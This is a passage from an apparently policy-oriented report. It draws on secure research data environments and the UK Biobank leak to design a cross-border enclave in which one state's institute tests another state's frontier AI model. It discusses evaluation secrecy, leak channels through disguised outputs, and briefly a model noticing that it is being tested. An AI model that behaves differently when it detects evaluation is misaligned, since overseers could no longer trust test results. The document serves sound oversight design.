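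Checking outputs mainly takes staff time. The SACRO statement calls two expert checkers a significant expense but gives no figure. For the institute, the time needed would depend on which results it wanted to take out of the enclave. Two people could check a table of ten topic scores in minutes. If the institute wanted all 2,000 transcripts and each took five minutes to read, two checkers would need 2,000 × 5 × 2 = 20,000 minutes, or about 42 eight-hour working days between them. They would also need to know enough biology to recognise dangerous advice, and both governments would have to trust them.

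Several offices are trying to use software to reduce the work. The new tool at Statistics Netherlands checks files as researchers submit them. ONS began a trial of the SACRO software in March 2025 to compare it with manual checking, according to DARE UK, a national programme for secure data research. The UK Data Service, which runs a secure lab for social science data, scheduled a similar project from August 2025 to October 2026 and said all its checks were still manual. Automation would also appeal to states A and B because software running inside a hardware enclave could check a result without anyone reading it. However, the existing tools handle common statistics, and Smith and colleagues' software runs alongside human checkers instead of replacing them.

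### Access across borders

In one early success, Germany's Institute for Employment Research, part of the Federal Employment Agency, arranged for researchers in the United States to use its labour market records from safe rooms at American universities. By 2013 it had several such access points, including one at the University of Michigan. The records stayed on servers in Germany, and the researchers saw them through a remote desktop. Wiltshire and colleagues say the institute later opened many more access points in Germany and abroad.

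The European Union's Data without Boundaries project, which had 28 partners and ran from May 2011 to April 2015, paid for researchers to use confidential records at seven data centres in four countries. It also tried to design a permanent European network. The project's *Final Report Summary* records that 40 research proposals were selected and 23 went ahead, fewer than the partners had expected. Many applicants did not know what data existed or how to get permission. Others already had travel money, or wanted to combine records from several countries, which the centres could not yet offer.

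The partners also needed a shared glossary before they could negotiate. "Confidential data" covered different kinds of files in different countries, and "remote access" could mean either a remote desktop or remote execution. AI researchers disagree in much the same way about where grey-box access ends.

The law turned out to be less of an obstacle than expected. National laws often did not mention access from abroad, and offices interpreted this omission differently. Offices that refused access often feared that they could not ensure security in another country or prosecute someone there for a breach. The project proposed a "circle of trust", whose members would accept the same rules on security and legal responsibility. Organisations that do the same work, with similar procedures and penalties, would have good reason to rely on each other.

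The project tested this idea with a link between the UK Data Archive and the German employment institute, which would let a researcher in a British safe room work on records held in Germany. The contract took long negotiations between legal and IT departments, and the partners admitted that they had greatly underestimated the organisational work. The link opened in the last month of the four-year project.

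A separate pilot connected three servers in France and Germany through a central node, as a first step towards letting researchers access several countries' records from one place. The technology worked, but the European Commission did not follow up on the pilot, according to *Towards a European Infrastructure of RDCs* (Silberman, 2024), a presentation on behalf of the network that came next.

Six data centres in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK founded the International Data Access Network (IDAN) in 2018. They started with what they could fund themselves. Silberman, Mueller and Lichtwardt, in *International Data Access Network (IDAN)*, describe a system of bilateral agreements under which each centre installs access points to the others' data. Each partner provides a safe room where local researchers can connect to the other partners' servers, and receives the same service in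 return. The centre that holds the data, together with its national authorities, still decides who may use it and what results may leave.

CASD, France's Secure Data Access Centre, says the partners based their agreements on a comparison of their security requirements and sanctions. Bilateral contracts are slower to extend than a single treaty. Four partners need up to six agreements to connect every pair, and six partners would need 15. But two centres can sign an agreement without waiting for the others.

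By October 2024, access points were working at four centres in three countries: CASD, the German employment institute, the German social science institute GESIS and the UK Data Service. Previously, GESIS had offered only on-site access, and the employment institute and the UK Data Service had allowed only on-site use or remote use from within their own countries. CASD already allowed remote access from elsewhere in the EU and, under specific conditions, from North America. Silberman puts the cross-border share of CASD's access points at 20%.

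The other two founders could not take part. Statistics Netherlands already gave foreign researchers remote access to its own data, but it had no safe room, and hosting other countries' access points was outside its mandate. ONS was still setting up remote access within the UK. Neither reason involved distrust of the partners. Wiltshire and colleagues say that statistics offices often have little incentive to invest in international access because it is not part of their job. *White Paper on Remote Access to Sensitive Data in the Social Sciences* (Bishop, Broeder and colleagues, 2022) adds that money was short and that countries had applied the EU's data protection law differently.

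The UK was cautious about letting researchers abroad use its controlled data. UK Data Service's *International Data Access Network (IDAN)* dates the first such access to 14 February 2022, four years after the network began. The UK started with selected datasets from academic studies that follow people over their lives, which researchers could reach from one safe room in Germany, and later added rooms at GESIS and CASD. In 2026 the service still listed the same four partners. It described plans for further access points as "to be confirmed", although in 2024 Silberman had mentioned talks with Germany's pension fund and Portugal's statistics office. The network's rooms are in use, but it has not grown beyond the centres that were able to join at the start.

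### What would change between rivals

States A and B could copy some of this directly. The company could keep its model on its own servers and give the institute access from a room elsewhere, as the IDAN partners do with their records. The states could also follow the UK's example and begin with a less sensitive model, such as an older one, before allowing tests of an unreleased one.

The location of the room would be harder to arrange. When a French researcher uses British records at CASD, the UK Data Service relies on French staff to enforce its conditions. If the institute worked from a room in state B, the staff watching the screens would answer to the government that the company fears. They could photograph transcripts or a description of the model's architecture without taking any files. A room in state A would solve that problem for the company, but state A would then have to admit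 staff from a rival state, who would be watched by state A's security services as they worked.

An IDAN-style link would not hide the institute's questions from the company either, and the company's output checkers would also read the model's answers. A hardware enclave might keep both private, but the experience of statistics offices does not show whether it would.

Penalties would also deter much less. The European partners could compare sanctions because each expected the other's authorities to punish a breach. State B is unlikely to prosecute an employee for stealing secrets on its orders. State A could still end access, but this would deter state B only if future tests were worth more to it than what it could steal now. Reciprocity would help if each state had frontier models that the other wanted to test, because a state that stole secrets would lose access to the other's models. If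 only state A had such a model, state B would have much less to lose.

Even without distrust between the partners, Data without Boundaries took almost four years to open one link, and IDAN took about as long to make the first British records available abroad. AI companies replace their leading models much faster than that. States A and B would therefore have to negotiate a standing arrangement and set up the rooms, contracts and checking rules before they knew which model they wanted to test.

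## The operating record of health data safe havens

Until fairly recently, a researcher who wanted patient records usually received a copy with the names removed. In England, plans to collect family doctors' records in a central database and send them on to many places caused a public outcry, and 3 million people opted out of having their records used in research, according to the Bennett Institute (2025), an Oxford research group. The institute also considers removing names inadequate protection, because the remaining details often identify a patient. Health Data Research UK's *Trusted Research* (2020) described a decisive shift from releasing data to having researchers analyse it inside a secure service.

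Most safe havens let vetted researchers view the records through a remote desktop. OpenSAFELY, which the Bennett Institute develops for English GP records, uses remote execution instead, so researchers never see the records.

### Remote desktops in Wales and Scotland

The SAIL Databank at Swansea University has held linked records about the people of Wales since 2007. *A Profile of the SAIL Databank on the UK Secure Research Platform* (Jones, Ford and colleagues, 2019) explains how it keeps identities apart from medical details. A hospital splits its file in two, sending the medical details to SAIL and the names, addresses and NHS numbers to a separate NHS body. That body replaces each identity with a code and passes the codes to SAIL, which attaches them to the medical details. Neither organisation receives both a patient's identity and their medical details.

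This division limits what either organisation could leak. States A and B could divide duties among their staff in a similar way, but they could not keep the weights and the questions apart throughout, because both have to be on the same machine for the test.

Researchers who want to use SAIL must pass an identity check, complete training and sign an agreement. An independent panel, which includes members of the public, reviews each project. Approved researchers then work with individual records on a remote desktop that logs what they do, and a senior analyst checks their results before release. Private companies cannot get direct access and must work with SAIL or another public body.

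By 2019 SAIL had more than 1,200 registered users and had supported over 300 projects, with about 30 new ones a year. SAIL Databank's *Apply to work with the data* says a panel decision takes around 12 weeks, though it can take longer if the data's owners must also approve. Fewer than 0.025% of the Welsh population, or under 800 people, had opted out, compared with 3 million people in England. The difference may partly reflect how many people had heard of each scheme.

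Scotland has regional safe havens in Aberdeen, Dundee, Edinburgh and Glasgow, and a national one. The Dundee haven covers 2.1 million people and offers more than 170 datasets, and *The Health Informatics Centre* reports 175 projects there. According to Edinburgh International Data Facility's *Scottish National Safe Haven*, the University of Edinburgh's computing centre, EPCC, runs the national haven's system, while a team at Public Health Scotland decides who gets access and a public benefit and privacy panel oversees the arrangement. States A and B would also want to keep the host from deciding who gets access, but the Scottish organisations all work under one legal system.

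The national haven has little information about what its users produce. In its response to Understanding Patient Data's *Secure Data Environment Survey* (2024), it said that many researchers do not report their publications after taking their results out.

### Sending the program to the records

OpenSAFELY began in 2020, when researchers urgently needed to know who was most at risk from COVID-19. It leaves GP records in the data centres of TPP and EMIS, the two companies that already store them for GP practices. It covers more than 99% of England's population, according to *OpenSAFELY* (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024).

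A researcher first writes a program that selects patients and calculates results. They test it on dummy data, which are randomly generated records in the same format as the real ones. They then upload the program and submit it to run on the real records inside the data centre. A public website logs every run, including who requested it and when. The researcher can keep the code private while developing it, but must publish it with the results or within 12 months of first running it on real records.

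Researchers see only summary tables and graphs, and at first only inside the secure environment. To take any of them out, they must explain what each file shows and get approval from two trained checkers. Between July 2021 and October 2022, the checkers received 447 requests. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that they gave a first answer to 91% within seven days and to about half within two. That answer could be a request for changes, so some results took longer to come out. In a timed sample of 75 requests, about 95% of reviews took less than half an hour.

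OpenSAFELY delivered its first analyses five weeks after it started, according to the Bennett Institute. By spring 2026, it reported more than 200 projects, 30 organisations and over 100 published outputs (OpenSAFELY, 2026).

A single program can also run in several places. For *Changes in medication safety indicators in England throughout the covid-19 pandemic*, a study of 57 million patients, researchers wrote their code once and ran it separately at TPP and EMIS. Checkers reviewed the summaries before the researchers combined them. States A and B could likewise each run an agreed test on their own model, then exchange scores. Neither model would leave its state. However, each state would need proof that the other had run the right test on the right model, whereas OpenSAFELY can rely on its hosts for that assurance.

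OpenSAFELY's software has already been used abroad. The January 2026 minutes of OpenSAFELY's oversight group record a pilot in a US data centre with the Global Burden of Disease project, an international effort to measure ill health. The minutes describe the pilot as a very positive experience but give no results.

### How close the parallel is

A sealed model test is more like OpenSAFELY than SAIL, because the institute in state B would also have to write its program without seeing the real material, perhaps testing it first on a mock model. A SAIL-style desktop would be closer to white-box access, because the institute's staff would look directly at the model's internals and remember what they saw.

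The AI tests could not be as open as OpenSAFELY, because the institute cannot publish its 2,000 questions. Anyone can look up what has run on OpenSAFELY and eventually read the code, which helps it win the trust of doctors and privacy campaigners. The two states could log a fingerprint of each test, which would later prove that nobody had swapped it for another but would not let outsiders check whether the program was secretly sending data out.

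OpenSAFELY's design also makes research harder. Nab and colleagues acknowledge that writing code and solving problems can take longer when researchers cannot look at the data. Dummy data do not reproduce the relationships between variables in real records, and they cannot show whether a study is feasible, so a researcher might write a complete program for studying a rare disease before discovering that too few patients have it. The institute would have similar trouble with a detector for evaluation awareness. If the mock model could not tell a test from real use, the institute would have nothing to try the detector on. A negative result from the real model could then mean either that the model was unaware or that the detector did not work.

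Researchers can still follow up a surprising result by submitting another program. The Bennett Institute considers the extra effort useful because it encourages them to decide on their hypotheses in advance. This helps in medical statistics, where anyone who tries enough comparisons will find a pattern by chance. It suits safety testing less well, because evaluators may need to find behaviour that nobody anticipated. Someone reading transcripts might notice the model saying that it is probably being tested, but evaluators who saw only ten topic scores would have no reason to look for such remarks.

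Even a fixed program can crash, and somebody then has to find out why. OpenSAFELY lets researchers read error logs inside the secure environment, but a badly written program can accidentally print patients' details there. OpenSAFELY's *Platform news* explains that in December 2025 the service limited the display to the last 10 kilobytes of each log, although support staff can provide the full log in exceptional cases. Ten kilobytes could hold 20 of the institute's 500-byte questions, so if the company's engineers needed to read the log to repair their inference code, they could see part of the test.

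OpenSAFELY also restricted some machine learning methods in 2024, partly because it could not pay for the extra computing and partly because, it said, no team anywhere had found a safe way to check some of the methods' outputs.

### Closures, delays and costs

OpenSAFELY effectively closed in July 2024, although nobody had broken into it. One reason was that it now had to exclude the records of patients who had opted out, which emergency rules had allowed it to use during the pandemic. If a patient moved from a TPP practice to an EMIS practice and then opted out, TPP had no way of knowing. NHS England, which is legally responsible for the service, also had yet to complete agreements with TPP and EMIS on handling the data and covering the companies' costs.

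The TPP half reopened on 7 August, after OpenSAFELY had removed everyone who had left a TPP practice while alive. This protected the opt-outs but made death rates look too high, because patients who had died stayed in the data while those who had moved away did not. In October the service's steering board allowed most of the missing patients back in. The EMIS half took much longer. In January 2026 the oversight group's minutes recorded an initial contract with Optum, EMIS's owner, as the first stage of restarting the service there.

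The closure shows how much power a host can have over an enclave. A and B could agree on the hardware, the code and the rules for releasing results and still be unable to run a test because they had not settled the host's contract. If the host answered to one of the two governments, the other might suspect the delay was deliberate.

OpenSAFELY also took a long time to expand beyond COVID-19. NHS England announced the plan in November 2023, but researchers could not apply until February 2026. By then more than 80% of GP practices had agreed to take part. Two advisory groups review each application. In *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform*, NHS England promised applicants an outcome by 31 May, and its *PAG minutes 11 August 2026* (2026) show a group that includes GP representatives still reviewing applications in August. The expanded service is a pilot that runs until 31 March 2027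 unless the government extends it.

Researchers also have to pay more. When applications opened, OpenSAFELY announced an NHS England charge of £25,000 per project, which its *Onboarding new users* describes as an annual licence. Scottish providers raised their prices in April 2025. SAIL's core funding for 2006 to 2025 was £12.2 million. Another British service, the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, had spent about £4.5 million on its secure environment by mid-2024, when it was only beginning to admit projects and had no results to list. These sums would be small for two governments testing frontier models, so A and B have more reason to worry about the delays.

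Some of the delay comes from differences between institutions. ADR UK's *Introducing the Researcher Access Service* attributes slow access in Scotland to organisations storing their records in separate systems. DARE UK's *Early Adopters* says that differing legal and governance rules make it hard to analyse data across several safe havens. Technical differences can be easier to overcome. For example, OpenSAFELY's query language works on two companies' databases that organise their records differently.

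Defenders of the safe havens reply that the checks have a purpose. The privacy group medConfidential, in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), argues that the rules make the research trustworthy. The Bennett Institute says its procedures keep results safe and help researchers write better code. SAIL describes its 12-week process as one of the fastest for data on its scale, and Scotland has introduced a separate approval panel for some projects to shorten the wait. These are good arguments for honouring opt-outs and checking results, but a less convincing defence of long negotiations over suppliers' costs.

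### Access by country

Some safe havens exclude outsiders even without rivalry between states. Futurescot reported that a new Scottish access service accepted only UK public-sector organisations. Others had to find an approved partner or ask Scottish staff to run the analysis. UK Biobank was much more open, with over 18,000 approved researchers from more than 50 countries by 2024, though it has also suffered a breach.

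The European Health Data Space regulation, which entered into force in the EU in March 2025, combines secure environments with a requirement for reciprocity. Researchers with a permit to study individual records will have to work in a secure processing environment, from which they may download only non-personal data, such as statistics. As adopted, the regulation applies most of its rules on research use from March 2029, so this system has no operating record yet. From the mid-2030s, a country outside the EU will be able to join the network connecting national services if it follows the same rules and gives EU researchers equivalent access to its own health data.

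On 2 April 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, announced that it would bar institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access databases. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) set 4 April as the starting date. According to a news report reposted by the University of Marburg (2025), the ban covered 21 databases and also halted projects in which researchers elsewhere had partners in those countries. The ban depends on where an institution is, not on a researcher's citizenship.

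NIH linked the ban to a Justice Department rule that took effect on 8 April 2025 and grew out of a 2024 order by President Biden. Ropes & Gray's *National Institutes of Health announces new restrictions* (2025) explains that the rule prohibits Americans from knowingly making certain data transactions with the six countries. The rule leaves some room for technical controls by permitting certain employment and supplier agreements if the American side meets security requirements. But its limits on bulk health data apply even if the data are encrypted or stripped of names.

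NIH has since added to these restrictions. In September 2025 it set stricter security standards for its databases, and in October it stopped most sharing of human tissue and other biological samples with the countries covered by the ban. An NIH notice from December 2025 still listed the database ban among its current measures.

Yicai Global's *US access ban to biomedical data to hinder innovative intl cooperation projects* reports that NIH also closed AnVIL, a cloud platform for analysing genetic data, to institutions in the six countries. Researchers can work on such a platform without moving the data, so the ban is harder to explain there than for databases that let approved users download copies, which nobody can control once they are abroad. Li (2025), writing in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, called the policy data protectionism and said national security was an excuse.

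The ban shows that a government may refuse a rival access whatever the protections are. It does not show that secure environments fail against a hostile state, because NIH applied a list of countries and did not assess how well each database was protected. An enclave that satisfied every engineer in state A could still be illegal for the institute in state B to use, so the two governments would need to write an explicit exception into their laws.

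The agreement would also need rules for ending access. NIH gave two days' notice, and a spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that it was ending ongoing projects as well. If state A did the same halfway through a test, the institute's questions and any unreleased results could be left on a machine in the other country. The agreement would have to specify who deletes them and how the institute could verify the deletion.

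## Audits and breach investigations

Researchers who work on confidential records agree to follow the owner's rules, and owners check in various ways whether they do. In Britain, the UK Statistics Authority accredits researchers, their projects and the secure environments they use under the Digital Economy Act 2017. NHS England has audited organisations that receive patient data and published the findings. In the United States, licences for restricted education data have allowed government inspectors to arrive unannounced. These schemes mostly cover organisations in the same country as the data's owner, where inspectors can go to court if they are refused.

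UK Biobank has less power over its users because many of them are abroad. It holds health data on 500,000 British volunteers, who agreed when they joined that researchers anywhere in the world could use it. In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese website offered some of these records, which had come from a secure platform in the UK. The charity's Oversight Committee investigated, and the report published in June (UK Biobank, 2026) describes how the platform failed and how little the charity could do in China.

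### Checking by annual report

UK Biobank admits only institutions that have a record of health research and are in countries not under British, American or EU sanctions. Staff also check each researcher's background. The institution then signs a three-year contract, called a Material Transfer Agreement, which forbids it to pass the data to anyone else and requires it to delete any copies when the project ends.

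After that, UK Biobank has relied mainly on what institutions tell it. Each files an annual report confirming that everyone with access is registered and that the institution is complying with the contract. An institution that fails to report loses access. Staff also compare publications with the approved project and look for registered researchers among the authors. This can expose a team that studied something without permission, but these checks could miss a thief who fills in the form correctly and publishes nothing.

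The contract also lets UK Biobank audit whether institutions have deleted the data. About 700 institutions with expired contracts had not confirmed deletion, despite reminders from UK Biobank. The committee gave no figures for past audits. It recommended auditing the riskiest cases as part of a new effort to remove old copies.

An audit across a border can enforce very little by itself. If a hospital in China refused to admit an auditor, UK Biobank could ban it from future projects but could not force it to comply. An auditor who was admitted would see the computers the hospital chose to show, and could not find a copy of the data on a drive at someone's home. The right to audit is therefore most useful against an institution that still wants access. The same would apply if the institute in state B wanted to check that the company in state A had deleted the institute's test questions. The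 company might cooperate while it needed the institute's approval for its next model, but might stop once it no longer did.

UK Biobank also judged its own platform, and said that it followed the Five Safes. But its "safe outputs" control consisted of staff reviewing researchers' publications, not checking results before release. In March 2026 the privacy group medConfidential warned in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform seemed to have no output checking and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes. Three months later the committee confirmed that the platform did not check outputs. UK Biobank did not expect the platform to be ready for NHS England's accreditation assessment until the end of 2027. States A and B would need to write down what each control consists of, and have someone else test it, before either accepted the other's assurance that its enclave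 was safe.

### The three listings

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its participants' records on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank, from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download for free. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

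The records did not contain names, addresses or NHS numbers. According to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026), the technology minister told the House of Commons that the records could include a person's gender, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, habits and measurements from biological samples. UK Biobank considers it possible but unlikely that someone could identify a participant by combining these details with public information.

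Staff traced the records by comparing samples with their own files. In the case that prompted the email, they posed as a buyer. The seller was offering records on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses, and sent screenshots that matched a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher told UK Biobank that a postgraduate not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported the data and put it up for sale.

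A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained a data extract from another listing, and staff matched it to a project at Tongji Hospital. The lead researcher there said that a temporary employee, who was also not registered, had used a registered researcher's account to gain access.

The remaining listing included a screenshot with identifiers that UK Biobank had issued to a joint project of Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and the China-Japan Union Hospital. The lead researcher at Chao-Yang contacted the seller, examined the dataset and reported that it was not theirs. UK Biobank asked for a copy and found that it had supplied those records to another project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained why a listing for the Shanghai project's data showed the joint project's identifiers.

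On 25 April another anonymous researcher accused MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis, of using participant records without permission. Staff could not match the sample they received to any project, but they matched a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University and told the university to have the data removed.

These investigations relied on being able to tell one project's copy from another's. States A and B could use the same technique by including a few distinctive questions in each version of the test, so that a leaked version could be traced to its source. This would help to settle who was responsible, though the leaked questions would no longer be secret.

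UK Biobank wrote to the first institutions and to Alibaba on 17 April, and asked the British government for help on 20 April. Alibaba removed the listings and set up automatic searches for new ones. The minister thanked the Chinese government for its quick and serious help. Two governments that compete in many areas had cooperated quickly on a leak. But the committee did not know who the sellers were working for, if anyone, and nothing in its account suggests that the Chinese state was involved. A government has good reason to help shut down private sellers who embarrass it, but state B would have no such reason if it had ordered the theft of a model itself.

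### How the records left the platform

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, it sent them copies of the data. It launched its secure platform for all researchers in 2021, mainly because whole genome sequences were too large to download, but kept sending copies of most other data. In mid-2024 it made the platform the default for all data and marked the files it supplied there as non-downloadable.

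The platform let researchers download files they had made themselves so that they could take out their results. Because the block applied to particular files rather than to the information in them, someone could open a protected file, alter it and save the altered version as a result. UK Biobank believes that this happened in all three cases. Its rules forbade this, and its training reminded researchers of the rules, but no person or program checked the files' contents.

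UK Biobank had known about this gap for some time. A consultancy began working with it to design automated output checks in March 2025, and that year UK Biobank, NHS England and the government agreed to keep GP records off the platform until the checks were ready. Data already on the platform stayed available in the meantime. Before the breach, UK Biobank described the planned checks as a way to gain official certification and receive GP records for the first time.

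UK Biobank estimated that checking results by hand would require more than 80 full-time staff, because the platform had tens of thousands of users who produced very different kinds of results. States A and B would not have this reason to skip manual checks, because their test might produce only one table of scores.

Monitoring did not stop the exports either. The American company that runs the platform watched for unusual downloads but could raise an alarm only afterwards. Earlier alerts had led UK Biobank to introduce multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. This helps against a stranger who has stolen a password, but not when a registered researcher gives a colleague both the password and the code. The committee did not establish whether the account holders in these cases had done so.

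UK Biobank also paid a company to search the internet and the dark web for its data, but none of its controls detected the listings. An independent risk expert who advised the committee concluded that UK Biobank might never have known about them without the tip-off. The researcher who emailed the tip-off asked for anonymity, even though the leak concerned private sellers. An employee of state B's institute who reported it for stealing from the company would be exposing their own government, so the company could hardly count on a warning.

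### What the investigators had to take on trust

The committee stressed that much of its account came from the hospitals and their lead researchers, and that UK Biobank had little opportunity to verify it. Tongji Hospital reported that it had inspected every storage device the temporary employee had used and found no more of the data. Second Xiangya reported that the postgraduate had been made to delete everything. UK Biobank could not independently confirm either statement.

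The platform's logs should have been better evidence, but UK Biobank had to get them from the company that ran the platform, and by June it had only begun to review them. The logs went back to mid-2024, and the committee warned that they might be incomplete. If the company in state A hosted a test and kept the only logs, the institute would have even less reason to rely on them after a suspected leak. The two sides would need a record that neither could alter, and would have to agree in advance on what it may contain, because a full log would expose the test questions.

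UK Biobank says it believes that nobody bought the data, but the evidence for this is weak. In the Commons, the minister relied on the vendor's belief that there had been no purchases. However, the contractor and the lead researcher at Chao-Yang had each obtained a dataset, so at least some sellers could deliver what they advertised. medConfidential (2026) rejects the official reassurance and claims that the detailed NHS data, the questionnaires and summaries of the genetic data have "all leaked". The committee's findings do not establish that, but they do not rule out further copies.

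The early public account was also incomplete. On 28 April the science minister, Lord Vallance, gave the House of Lords the names of three hospitals, but these were connected with only two of the listings. UK Biobank identified Tongji Hospital after its contractor obtained the extract, and its analysis of the copy from Chao-Yang pointed to yet another hospital. If an agreement between A and B required an immediate and final verdict on who caused a leak, one side could easily accuse the wrong people.

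The investigation was also not fully independent. The committee consisted of three UK Biobank trustees and two outside members of the charity's information governance committee. Its secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, who had helped respond to the breach and was one of the executives the committee interviewed. The outside risk expert attended those interviews and wrote a separate commentary. The committee was nevertheless frank about UK Biobank's failings, including the missing output check and the delays in telling the board and participants. Neither A nor B would likely accept an investigation that the other's host ran this way.

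### Copies released before the platform

Even a perfect airlock would have left a lot of data outside UK Biobank's control. Researchers on more than 4,000 projects received copies between 2012 and mid-2024, and about 3,000 projects still held theirs when UK Biobank restricted downloads. About 1,200 still did by April 2026, and the last of these projects should finish by April 2027. UK Biobank had also exempted some 200 institutions from the new policy after researchers who analyse medical images complained that the platform lacked the tools they needed.

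Researchers had already made some of this data public by accident. Scientific journals often require researchers to publish the code behind their results, usually on sites such as GitHub, and some uploaded participants' records with it. Others could then copy the records before anyone took them down. The Guardian reported on these postings on 14 March 2026, a month before the Xianyu listings came to light. Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, replied that the researchers had posted the data unintentionally and that there was no evidence that any participant had been identified unwillingly.

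The committee aims to prevent accidental postings by reducing the number of copies. If the records exist only on the platform, researchers cannot accidentally publish them along with code from their own computers. This depends on thousands of researchers deleting the copies they already have, and a signed confirmation cannot prove that they did.

States A and B would face the same problem with any secret that had left its owner before the test. If the company had once given its weights to a partner, an enclave could not protect them from a leak there. If the institute had already sent its 2,000 questions through another developer's ordinary interface, it could not be sure who had them. The arrangement would be most useful for new questions and for models whose weights have never left the company.

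### Repairs and a long closure

UK Biobank's board accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations:

1. Tell a standing committee of the board about serious incidents within 24 hours.
2. Be able to contact all participants on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of the security of systems and data.
4. Review how researchers get access, how UK Biobank monitors them and what sanctions it uses.
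5. Set up an internal security team to look for misuse and exposed data.
6. Remove old downloads as far as possible, and audit deletions according to risk.
7. Stop participants' records from leaving the platform.
8. Commission research into the risk of identifying people from the data.
9. Reconsider how much risk the board is willing to accept.

The first two respond to delays. UK Biobank took six days to inform the government and seven to inform its full board. It closed the platform on 23 April, nine days after the anonymous email, so other users could have exploited the same gap in the meantime. Nine days would be far too long for a model test, because a thief could remove all the institute's questions in one small file. States A and B would each need to be able to switch the enclave off as soon as either suspected a leak.

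UK Biobank at first expected a short interruption and told 28,582 researchers that the platform should be available again in early May. In his April message to participants, Collins described daily monitoring and a strict limit on the size of exported files, with automated checks to follow around the end of the year.

As with test questions, small secrets would still have fitted within the limit. A yes-or-no answer to whether each of the 500,000 participants has a particular disease needs only one bit per person. With the participants in a fixed order, the whole list takes up

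500,000 ÷ 8 = 62,500 bytes,

which is smaller than many ordinary charts. The committee instead decided that the platform should stay closed until UK Biobank had an output check, whether manual or automatic.

In the automated version, an airlock will hold each file a researcher wants to take out, and an AI "decision engine" will judge whether the file contains participants' records. The executive summary of the committee's report set a target of early 2027 for the system, but a more detailed schedule had the decision engine finished between April and June 2027. UK Biobank also plans to restrict what users can upload. The committee was also concerned that participants' records could leave the platform in the weights of AI models trained there.

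Collins (2026) later announced in *UKB-RAP* that the platform would reopen in phases from September. Researchers would at first be unable to download anything, and a manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* set three conditions. Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the public bodies that supply health records had to approve, and each institution had to show that it had met its obligations, including deleting data from finished projects. The last condition gives UK Biobank more leverage than its reminders did, at least over institutions that want to return.

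The platform was still closed in mid-September. On 22 October Collins said an independent security firm had found that the platform met the security requirements, but that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. The Chinese news outlet Caixin reported this in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) on 13 November, adding that UK Biobank would examine researchers and institutions more closely. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a briefing on 16 December about a "staged reopening" and what they will be able to take off the platform.

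The closure has disrupted work for people who had nothing to do with the breach. UK Biobank stopped analyses while they were running, and researchers worried about missing deadlines for theses and funded projects. It later extended all projects by six months. It also closed applications that were under review, according to UK Biobank's *My application was under review when the UKB-RAP closed* (2026), so those applicants have to start again. UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) says the next data release should come in the first half of 2027.

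UK Biobank notified the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, on 17 April and answered its questions by 5 May. On 29 April, the ICO's criminal investigations section made a separate inquiry into whether someone outside UK Biobank had committed an offence. The committee's June report recorded no outcome from either inquiry. The Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics, said in *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026) that it was investigating whether there had been a serious breach of UK Biobank's ethics approval. That approval had been due for review in April, and UK Biobank had obtained a six-month extension.

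On 2 July the Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), guidance on giving approved users access to genetic data. BioNews (2026) reports that the guidance centres on the Five Safes framework. UK Biobank had already claimed to follow that framework before the breach, so the guidance will make a difference only if someone checks how organisations apply it.

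### Which failures matter for a model test

Borrowed credentials would be a fairly small problem for states A and B. A supervised room makes it hard for a stranger to use someone else's account, and a single test would need few accounts. More importantly, state B would not need to borrow an account, because it could choose a spy as an official member of the institute's team, and the spy would pass every identity check.

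Unchecked outputs are a much greater danger, because either side could disguise weights or questions as test results, just as the sellers apparently disguised patients' records. The two states could protect themselves better than UK Biobank can by setting the format of the results before the test, such as ten whole numbers between 0 and 200, and having the enclave reject anything else. UK Biobank cannot do this because its researchers need to take out graphs, tables and new kinds of analysis, and white-box evaluators would have similar needs.

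In a model test, a leaked copy of the model would do more lasting damage than the loss of an output check, because an airlock can be repaired but a stolen model cannot be recalled. UK Biobank can at least ask institutions to delete old files, and most of them probably want to stay on good terms with it. State B would have no reason to admit having a copy of the company's weights. A leaked set of questions would be less serious for the institute if it could write new ones, although that takes expert time.

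Weak remedies abroad would also matter more in AI testing. UK Biobank banned the hospitals it considered responsible, while NIH had excluded whole countries. A ban on one hospital gives other institutions a reason to supervise their staff, because most have research of their own to lose. An outside researcher quoted by the Science Media Centre praised the committee for resisting the temptation to "treat every researcher as a risk". That policy is sensible for a medical database whose users are mostly honest. But if the institute in state B is itself working for the people who want the model, the company has no separate employer to complain to.

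## Inspections of one state's technology by another

Statistics offices, safe havens and UK Biobank built their enclaves for users they mostly had reason to trust. In a few cases, though, inspectors have examined technology from a country their own government distrusted. From 2010, British staff with security clearances searched for weaknesses in the products of Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. Microsoft and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky have let governments read their code in supervised rooms. The United States and Russia, and later Britain and Norway, worked on instruments to confirm the contents of a sealed nuclear container without revealing the weapon's design.

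### A Huawei laboratory with British staff

The British telephone company BT had been buying equipment from Huawei since 2005. In *Foreign Investment in the Critical National Infrastructure*, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee quoted an official warning that an attack through Huawei's equipment "would be very difficult to detect or prevent". When other British operators also began buying from Huawei, the government suggested that Huawei pay for a centre where people with British security clearances could examine its products.

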